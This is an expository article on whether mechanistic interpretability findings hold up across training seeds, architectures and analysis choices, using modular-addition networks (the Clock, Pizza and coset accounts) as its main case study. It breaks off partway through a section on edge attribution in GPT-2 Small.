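# How well interpretability findings hold across seeds, architectures and analysis choices

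## What an interpretability finding claims and what might change it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and computations that produce it. Much of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A typical finding is that a particular component has a specific function, such as copying names from earlier in the sentence or responding to medical text.

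Such findings usually come from one trained model. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Training runs that differ only in their seed produce independently trained copies, which tend to perform about equally well but have different weights. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit analysis looks at a single model, often at a single snapshot from its training. Researchers who find a mechanism in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers in the field often study, typically do not know whether a GPT-2 Small trained from another seed has it too. Whether that matters depends on what the finding claims.

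### One sentence through a transformer

A language model should continue the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A tokeniser, a procedure fixed before training, first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. "Colosseum" may be one token or several, depending on the tokeniser. The model then looks up a vector for each token. This is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

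Each layer consists of two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and it contains several attention heads working side by side. At the position of "in", a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and the earlier ones. The match scores become weights that sum to one, and the head adds up value vectors from those positions in the same proportions. In this way it can carry information about the Colosseum to the end of the prompt, where the model needs it. With the residual vectors stacked in a matrix $X$, and leaving out the mask that hides later tokens, the block's output is a sum over its $h$ heads:

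$$\text{Attn}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}(XW_{K,i})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)XW_{V,i}W_{O,i}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of a head's query and key vectors, and the $W$ matrices hold learned weights. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately:

$$\text{FF}(x)=W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

Each entry of the hidden vector $\phi(W_1x+b_1)$ is a neuron. One row of $W_1$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and one column of $W_2$ determines what it adds to the residual stream. The activation function $\phi$ is nonlinear. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. The gated SwiGLU applies a smooth nonlinearity to one linear function of the input and multiplies the result by another linear function of the input.

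Normalisation layers keep the vectors at a standard size. The simplest in common use is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. It divides a vector of $n$ numbers by their root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j^2}}\;g_i$$

The gains $g_i$ are learned numbers, one per coordinate. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and usually adds a learned offset at the end. With all gains at 1 and no offset, RMSNorm turns the vector (1, 7) into (0.2, 1.4), while LayerNorm turns it into (−1, 1).

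Designers also have to decide where the normalisation goes. Writing $F$ for either block, $x$ for the residual stream before it and $y$ for the stream after it, the three main arrangements are:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{post-norm:}\quad & y=\text{Norm}(x+F(x))\\ \text{pre-norm:}\quad & y=x+F(\text{Norm}(x))\\ \text{sandwich norm:}\quad & y=x+\text{Norm}(F(\text{Norm}(x)))\end{aligned}$$

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, and Llama 3 uses pre-norm. Gemma 2 uses sandwich norm, which *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies under the name in its title. Where normalisation is placed affects which research tools work. Under pre-norm, no normalisation acts on the residual stream itself, so a researcher can convert the stream halfway through the network directly into a provisional prediction. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, notes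 that this method fails under post-norm, because each later normalisation transforms everything accumulated so far.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual vector by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and if the model has recalled the fact correctly, "Rome" gets one of the highest.

### Kinds of finding, and how patching tests them

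Some findings concern a single neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes one that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Others assign a role to an attention head. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. Still others identify a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that together carry out a task. The best-known circuit completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", and its key components are "name mover" heads.

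Two other kinds of finding concern directions in a model's activations, which need not correspond to any neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A finding about an SAE feature might be that it is active on legal text and little else. A finding about a steering vector might be that adding it to the residual stream makes the model's replies more formal.

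A component can be active at the right moments without the model using it, so researchers test for use by intervening. The standard intervention is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one feed-forward block, with the saved one. They measure how far the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" move, and repeat this for every component of interest. The two prompts share the same language, grammar and kind of fact requested, so any shift comes from components that handle the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate where the model keeps track of the language.

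A common way to score a patch is the share of behaviour it restores, which *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, defines as

$$\text{share restored}=\frac{m_p-m_0}{m_1-m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the model's performance on the clean prompt, $m_0$ its performance on an altered ("corrupted") prompt, and $m_p$ its performance on the altered prompt after the patch. A simple measure of performance is the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. If this difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the altered prompt and 2 after the patch, the patch has restored 6/8, or 75 per cent, of the behaviour.

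The direction of a patch can change which parts an experiment identifies. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C that needs input from both A and B. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that A plays no part. Noising A breaks the behaviour, which shows that A is involved. If C needs only one of the two inputs, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising just one has no effect and so misses its role.

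Real models contain either-or arrangements, in which either of two components can do the job. When a researcher disables a name mover head, a backup head takes over some of its work, so an important head can look like a minor one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. They also stress that a patching result applies only to the distribution of prompts used to obtain it. A circuit that explains one sentence template has not been shown to explain how the model handles names in general.

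### What it means for two models to have the same mechanism

The hope that findings from one network will apply to others is called the universality hypothesis. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* as the third of three "speculative claims" about neural networks. The first was that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input that correspond to directions in activation space. The second was that weights connect features into circuits. The third reads "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." As evidence, they found both neurons that detect curves and neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture in four image-model architectures. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it covered only low-level visual features.

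Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If universality were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year".

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that models share common principles, which each model implements in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Under the weak form, a researcher can still learn the general algorithm by studying one network, but the specific features and circuits found there will not carry over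 to the next.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which two networks can be "the same". At the functional level, they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. At the algorithmic level, they also go through the same steps, as when every transformer trained to sort a list learns the same sorting procedure. At the representational level, their internal states contain the same information, such as a token's position in the text. At the implementation level, individual components, such as induction heads, specialise in the same computations. Networks can agree to different degrees at each level. Weak universality is roughly agreement on the algorithm without agreement on the implementation.

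Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, starts from the components instead and proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another. His example, from the plain-language companion piece *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, is an imaginary discovery that two heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, a very small open model, attach adjectives to their nouns. The table applies each axis to such "noun phrase heads".

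| Axis | What the two mechanisms share | A claim about noun phrase heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Every copy has heads that attach adjectives to nouns |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | The heads emerge after about two billion tokens |
| Positional | Their layer, in absolute or relative terms | The heads sit near the middle of the network |
| Relational | Their links to other components | The heads take input from heads that attend to the previous token |
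| Configurational | Their region or geometry in weight space | The heads' weights occupy the same region |

Trott considers only agreement on the functional axis strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same, though agreement on the other axes adds confidence. A mechanism can agree on one axis and vary on another. In his measurements, for example, the time at which one simple type of head appeared was more consistent than its location. Trott uses "functional" to describe the job a component does, whereas Gurnee and colleagues use it for input-output behaviour and would class a component's job as implementation.

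### Why the coordinates need not match

The table has no row for "head 1 and head 2", because nothing in the architecture ties a job to a number. The same is true of neurons, as a feed-forward block with one input and two ReLU neurons shows:

$$y=3\,\text{ReLU}(2x-1)-\text{ReLU}(x+1)$$

Neuron 1 has input weight 2, bias −1 and output weight 3. Neuron 2 has input weight 1, bias 1 and output weight −1. Now swap them, moving each neuron's three numbers together:

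$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\; b_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix},\; W_2=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\;\longrightarrow\;\; W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\; b_1'=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\; W_2'=\begin{pmatrix}-1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

For $x=2$ the first version gives 9 − 3 and the second −3 + 9. Both output 6, and they agree for every other input too, since the swap only changes the order of a sum. In general, any permutation matrix $P$ gives an equivalent block with weights $PW_1$, $Pb_1$ and $W_2P^{\top}$ (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*). A block with $h$ neurons therefore has $h!$ equivalent orderings, and the seed in effect determines which one training produces. With ReLU, two neurons can also replace one, because $\text{ReLU}(z)=\text{ReLU}(0.3z)+\text{ReLU}(0.7z)$, so even the number of neurons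 that compute a given function can differ between equivalent networks. This identity does not hold exactly for GELU.

The outputs of attention heads in a layer are also summed, so reordering the heads within that layer doesn't change the result. Moving a head to a different layer would change its input, which for a head in layer 4 includes the outputs of layers 1 to 3.

The whole residual stream can also be rotated without changing the function the model computes, if every matrix that writes to it or reads from it is adjusted to match. Each coordinate of the stream then becomes a mixture of the old ones. This works with RMSNorm because, apart from its gains, it only rescales a vector by an amount that depends on the vector's length. Rotation leaves that length unchanged, so rotating before the normalisation gives the same result as rotating after it. Theus and colleagues extend the argument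 to LayerNorm, whose mean subtraction can be folded into neighbouring weights.

The gains complicate this because each one stretches a single coordinate, and after a 45-degree turn the old axis no longer lines up with any single new one. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that when distinct gains are left in place, the only rotations or reflections of an RMSNorm stream that preserve the model's output exactly are reorderings of the coordinates combined with sign flips. Under LayerNorm, a sign flip must also apply to all coordinates at once. Absorbing the gains into adjacent weights makes all rotations possible again. Sweeney checked the permitted changes on seven models, and the output scores moved by at most 0.00013. In GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, flipping signs independently is not permitted, and doing so moved the scores by about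 106.

Training is also more likely to produce some of the permitted rotations than others. In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special significance, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in practice they do. It tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

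Neuron 17 in one copy of a model need not correspond to neuron 17 in another, so researchers have to match the parts before they can test a claim about it. They can, for example, search the second model for the neuron whose activations correlate best with those of the neuron in the first. Failing to find the same behaviour at the same index is therefore no evidence against universality. Symmetries allow equivalent models to look different, but researchers have to measure whether two trained copies are in fact equivalent, and the results so far are mixed. After aligning independently trained GPT-2 models with permutations and rotations, Theus and colleagues could interpolate linearly between their weights with little or no loss in performance, which suggests that relabelling accounted for much of the difference. Sweeney compared models from separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5,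 using only reorderings and sign flips, and found stable partners for only 0.5 to 3.1 per cent of the residual coordinates. The two results are compatible because Sweeney's comparison allowed fewer kinds of alignment and involved models that differ in more than their seed.

### The analysis, the seed and the architecture

A finding can fail to reappear in the same weights because the analysis changed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt can change which parts of a model look important. One older method adds random noise to the prompt's token vectors, but if the noise is slightly weaker than its inventors used, the model can still recover the right answer. Changing the seed used to train an SAE is also a change in the analysis, because it leaves the language model untouched.

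Variation from the model's seed is separate, and detecting it requires independently trained copies of the model. Gurnee and colleagues treat a new seed as the smallest possible change to a model, so agreement between seeds gives a rough bound on the agreement to expect under larger changes. Larger changes include changes to the architecture, such as the kind and placement of normalisation, the activation function and the model's size. In practice the tokeniser belongs with these, although it is strictly a choice about the data.

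A difference between findings from two models trained with different seeds means little until one knows how much the results vary when the same analysis is repeated on one model. If a circuit-finding method returns different heads for each new sample of prompts, it will also return different heads for two seeds, even if both models work the same way.

These distinctions affect whether a finding can support a claim about one model or about a class of models. "Heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 attach adjectives to nouns" can be a good claim about one model if it is supported by interventions on that model over a wide enough range of prompts. "Small language models develop heads that attach adjectives to nouns" is a claim about a class, and supporting it requires a sample of models, a statement of which class the sample represents, and a description that does not depend on arbitrary labels. Biderman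 and colleagues give the invented example "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" and argue that, if the particular neurons vary from run to run, this is the wrong level of description for a scientific theory. Sampling is also difficult because, as Trott observes, the available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests and were not chosen to represent the space of possible models.

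Claims about classes of models may be less necessary if automated tools can quickly find the circuits in each new model, since there is then less need to guess from the last one. Trott partly agrees but argues that a large catalogue of individual circuits would still need a vocabulary for describing how they differ and why. For someone who monitors one frozen set of weights, a claim about those weights may well be enough. Once the developer retrains the model, that claim no longer applies, and only a claim about the class gives any reason to expect the same mechanism in the successor.

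## Modular addition: do small networks learn one algorithm?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around to zero at a fixed number $p$, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. A network trained on the task receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and has to pick the right sum from $p$ candidates. With $p=59$ there are only 3,481 possible questions, so researchers can run a trained network on all of them and compare its outputs with an exact formula. Modular addition is one of the most completely understood cases in interpretability, but researchers still disagree about whether different networks solve it in the same way.

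### The Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of all pairs, with $p=113$. The network memorised its training pairs early on but failed on the rest. It started to answer unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the trained network added.

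The network first places each number on a circle. For a whole-number frequency $f$, the vector that the network looks up for $a$ contains $\cos(ka)$ and $\sin(ka)$, where $k=2\pi f/p$. These are the coordinates of a point at angle $ka$. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, and at frequency 2 the numbers go round it twice.

The attention and feed-forward blocks then add the two angles, using the identities from school trigonometry:

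$$\begin{aligned}\cos(k(a+b))&=\cos(ka)\cos(kb)-\sin(ka)\sin(kb)\\ \sin(k(a+b))&=\sin(ka)\cos(kb)+\cos(ka)\sin(kb)\end{aligned}$$

Finally, the output weights for each candidate answer $c$ contain $\cos(kc)$ and $\sin(kc)$, and combining them with the previous result gives the candidate's logit:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}(a,b,c)=\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

This equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer and is smaller for every other candidate. At a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high because they are next to the correct one on the circle. The network therefore adds the waves from several frequencies, which all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

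A sum of those five waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network clearly worse, and keeping only those five cut its loss (its average error) by 70 per cent. Networks with other depths and prime moduli gave broadly similar results.

### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies value vectors by weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention weights at a constant, so the attention block could only add the two numbers' vectors. The networks still learned the task perfectly, and many still arranged the numbers on circles but computed the answer from them in a different way.

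Instead of adding angles, these networks take the midpoint between the two points:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\;\sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees, so their midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 210 degrees. The pair 1 and 1, which also sums to 2, has its midpoint at 30 degrees, on the opposite side. Every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint on the line through both directions, and every other answer has its own line. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza, hence the name.

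Doubling the angle merges the two slices, since twice 30 degrees and twice 210 degrees are both the direction of 2. ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately. Two of them make an absolute value, because $|z|=\text{ReLU}(z)+\text{ReLU}(-z)$, and $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting logit is

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(a,b,c)=\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

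The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's logit. The first factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, for example, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums, but they all have their midpoint at the centre.

No two numbers are exactly opposite when $p$ is odd, but some come close. For example, when $p=59$ and $a-b=29$, the first factor at frequency 1 is $|\cos(29\pi/59)|$, about 0.03, and the right answer scores only 0.00015 higher than the next best. At frequency 2 the factor is $|\cos(58\pi/59)|$, about 0.999, and the margin is 0.0057, nearly forty times as large. A Pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that pairs with a small factor on one circle have a large factor on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut one such network down to a single circle, its accuracy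 fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, whereas a Clock network cut down to three circles still got everything right.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues classified networks with two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for $a$ and in the vector for $b$. The two responses are identical in a network that only adds the vectors, but generally differ in one that multiplies them. Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on $a-b$, so Pizza networks should score low. Their example network with constant attention had a gradient symmetricity of 99 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.17. Their example with ordinary attention had 33 per cent and 0.85.

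They then trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks switched at a larger share. After several tries, they also got a network of width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention to learn Pizza, so width can outweigh the type of attention. Replacing ReLU with GELU made little difference.

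Most runs did not fit neatly into either class. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks passed the test for circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these arrangements. However, the test is strict, and a network that mixes two frequencies in one direction can fail it while still computing with waves.

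Even a textbook Pizza looks different when one takes in the whole output. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, fitted both formulas to the complete logits of a network with constant attention. The Clock formula fitted better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza formula. They traced the discrepancy to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

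$$-\cos(k(a-b))\,\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

which is large and positive exactly where the Pizza is weak. In the example above, its first factor at frequency 1 is 0.999. In the right proportion, this term cancels most of the dependence on $a-b$, leaving nearly a Clock at the output. Yip and colleagues still found the Pizza mechanism inside the network, where the feed-forward block doubles angles by approximating an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. So the output formula alone is a poor guide to which of the two mechanisms produced it.

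They trained another 150 copies from other seeds, and this time the seed also determined the choice of training pairs. Most copies had three to five main frequencies, and across the copies all possible frequencies turned up about equally often.

### From clocks to permutations

The integers under modular addition form a group, a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each combination. The permutations of five objects form another group, $S_5$, which has 120 elements. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: addition with moduli 113 and 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and three groups of permutations. For each group, they trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without attention, with four seeds each. They also trained the MLP on $S_5$ in a separate run of 50 seeds.

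Their proposed algorithm generalises the Clock. A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. This trace is largest when $c=ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by the angles $ka$ and $kb$, and the trace is $2\cos(k(a+b-c))$.

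Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in every group and both architectures. A group usually has several representations, and the networks varied in which ones they learned. Most of the 50 networks on $S_5$ learned the simplest one, which records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, together with one that uses 4 × 4 matrices. Others learned a different 4 × 4 representation or a 5 × 5 one, and none learned the 6 × 6 one. The number of representations and the order in which they appeared during training also varied between seeds. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

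Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up for permutations of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion about the algorithm. The task is to complete a multiplication table from a sample of its entries, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses it in the same form. According to Stander and colleagues, the networks do this with cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that a subgroup divides the group into. For example, all the permutations that put object 1 in position 5 form a coset.

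In their account, a typical neuron adds two numbers. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on its block, and the second contributes a number from the same list. The two numbers sum to zero if and only if the product of the permutations puts a certain object in a certain position. Five objects give 25 combinations of object and position, and the network can identify the product from which of these hold, without multiplying any matrices.

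The evidence for cosets comes from many seeds, with 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. Grouping permutations by coset helped to explain the values of over 99 per cent of neurons, and for the vast majority those values were almost constant within each coset. Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with an absolute value in the trained networks. They reasoned that if a neuron signals whether two numbers cancel, the sign of their sum shouldn't matter, and ReLU loses information by setting negative sums to zero. After the change, accuracy was 100 per cent and the loss was lower, which there is no reason to expect under the matrix account.

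Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Stander and colleagues prove that counting shared cosets yields logits that correlate with the traces in the matrix account. Removing the relevant directions from the activations damages the network under either account, because those directions also carry the coset information. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the even-or-odd case, where the matrices are single numbers. They did not repeat all the original ablations, but their account explains more and makes a riskier prediction that came true.

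The dispute is about how to interpret the networks, not about differences between seeds. Chughtai and colleagues found their algorithm in every network they examined, and Stander and colleagues found theirs in almost every neuron of 228 networks. Repeating an analysis over more seeds can show that a pattern is stable, but if two explanations predict the same pattern, it can't show which is correct.

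### A more abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock, Pizza and coset networks all follow one template based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder restricts the number to a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 that lies in both.

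A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets of this kind. McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. A neuron with a wave of that frequency is active on such a set. In their template, the network uses a handful of frequencies, each with neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer, and the output layer finds where these cosets overlap.

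They tested the template on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, under a wide range of training settings. In the first layer, each neuron's input was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. Across much of that range, they could replace neurons with fitted waves without lowering the network's accuracy, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. Nanda and colleagues had described neurons with products of waves, but they fitted the neurons' activations after the ReLU, so the two findings need not conflict.

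The template also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if $m$ frequencies are drawn at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m>\frac{2\ln p-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

A network needs five frequencies when $p=59$, and only nine when $p=5900$, for the correct answer's logit to lead the others by a tenth of the maximum logit with 90 per cent probability. In trained networks of every type tested, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

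This is good evidence that the networks share a description that makes numerical predictions, but not that they carry out the same steps. The theorem assumes that the logits are a plain sum of Clock waves, so it leaves out the factor that distinguishes the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues write that an abstract algorithm "leaves room for different low-level implementations", and they give Clock and Pizza circuits as an example. The link to permutations is even looser, because they trained no networks on permutations and relied on the results of Stander and colleagues.

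### Comparing the shapes of representations

Several of the same researchers made a stronger claim in December 2025. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention implement the same algorithm, and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They compared four architectures: the two kinds of transformer, an MLP that adds the vectors for $a$ and $b$ before its first layer, and an MLP that receives the two vectors side by side.

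They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and studied the inputs to each group. If each neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, the shape that the 3,481 pairs form depends on where the waves peak. When each neuron's two waves peak at the same position, the pairs form a flat disc, which is the set of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm uses. When the two peak positions are independent, the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of $a$ and $b$ separate.

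Both transformers and the adding MLP mostly produced discs, and the side-by-side MLP produced a torus. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as their examples of a Clock and a Pizza both produced discs for the frequency groups examined, with two dimensions explaining over 99 per cent of the variance. The supposed Clock thus appears to add the two vectors much as the Pizza does, at least up to the first layer of neurons.

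Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which pair $(a,b)$ activated each neuron most. They compared the distributions of these pairs across architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. The discrepancy was 0.02 to 0.03 between the two transformers and around 0.2 between each transformer and the side-by-side MLP. With so many networks, even the smaller discrepancy was statistically significant.

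On the older measures, the transformers look less alike. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and output, and found a discrepancy of 0.77 between the two transformers, compared with 1.35 between the two MLPs, which sit at opposite extremes. Individual networks overlapped, so the measure can't always be used to identify which kind of attention a network has, but on average the logits of the two types respond differently to their inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain the waves in $a+b$ that a Clock would produce, and they describe attention in these networks as a weak nonlinearity.

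The theorem behind the disc and the torus adds less than it may seem to, because it assumes that every neuron's input is a sum of separate waves in $a$ and $b$. That assumption already excludes the products that define the Clock, so the argument depends on how well real neurons fit it. The fit is good in the first layer. The study supports the claim that the two transformers build nearly the same representation at that stage, which undermines a sharp division into Clocks and Pizzas. Extending this claim to the side-by-side MLP also requires treating a disc as a flattened torus. But flattening loses information, because pairs of opposite numbers with different sums merge at the centre of the disc and stay apart on the torus.

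### Which description a new seed would confirm

The earlier distinction between algorithm, representation and implementation helps here, but it is too coarse for the published results. Researchers can compare descriptions by what each would let them predict about a network trained from a new seed.

| Description | How far it holds | What it predicts for a new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Waves at a few frequencies overlap at the right answer | Most networks tested with learned embeddings, across architectures | Roughly how many frequencies there will be |
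| The first layer sees a disc or a torus | Depends mainly on how the architecture combines its inputs | Whether opposite numbers merge at a given frequency |
| The logits behave like a Clock or a Pizza | Shifts with attention and width, with overlap between types | How the right answer's lead depends on $a-b$, though only loosely |
| The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | One trained network | Nothing |

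The description in the first row of the table is the most universal but the least informative about errors. These networks can all learn the same algorithm in this sense, but knowing that doesn't help predict which sums a damaged or pruned network will get wrong. For example, a Pizza cut down to one circle fails on pairs that are nearly opposite on that circle, and finding them requires the exact frequency, which changes with the seed.

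### What carries over to language models

Networks trained on the same data to perfect accuracy can still use different internal mechanisms, even on a task as simple as modular addition. A language model's good performance on a task is therefore weak evidence that it uses the mechanism found in another model. The dispute over permutations also shows that two competing explanations can both pass ablation tests in many networks. Stander and colleagues needed an experiment for which the two explanations predicted different results, and they had every possible input and a complete mathematical theory of the task to help them find it. They point out that researchers who study real-world models have neither.

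Results on modular addition don't show how much language models vary between seeds. One reason to expect less variation in language models is that modular addition with a prime modulus is unusually symmetrical. Multiplying every number by the same constant turns one frequency into another and leaves the task unchanged, so nothing in the data favours frequency 14 over frequency 15. Text has few such symmetries. A model can't swap the roles of "Paris" and "because", for example. But networks can vary between seeds even without this kind of symmetry. The representations of $S_5$ differ in size and in how well they solve the task, yet the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained still learned different ones from seed to seed.

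There are also reasons to expect more variation in larger models. These networks had one task and, in most experiments, one layer, and Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. A language model can place a computation in many different layers and run several partial solutions in parallel. Experiments are needed to determine which of these effects is stronger.

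## Repeating circuit discovery on the same language model

The baseline for any comparison between seeds is the variation within a single model. For circuits, this is easy to measure because software can now find them automatically. An analyst can change the prompts or a setting, repeat the search on the same weights, and count the connections the two circuits share. In several recent studies, the two circuits often shared fewer than half of their combined connections.

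### How edge attribution finds a circuit

The search treats the model as a graph. Its nodes are the initial token vectors, the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks and the final logits. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so any later component can read it, and each such link is an edge. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head reads separately for its queries, keys and values. The number of edges into heads is therefore

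$$36\sum_{b=0}^{11}(1+13b)=31{,}320$$

because a head in layer $b$ (counting from 0) can read from the token vectors and from 13 components in each earlier layer. The feed-forward blocks add 1,014 edges and the logits 157, which makes 32,491 in total. A circuit is a selection of these edges.

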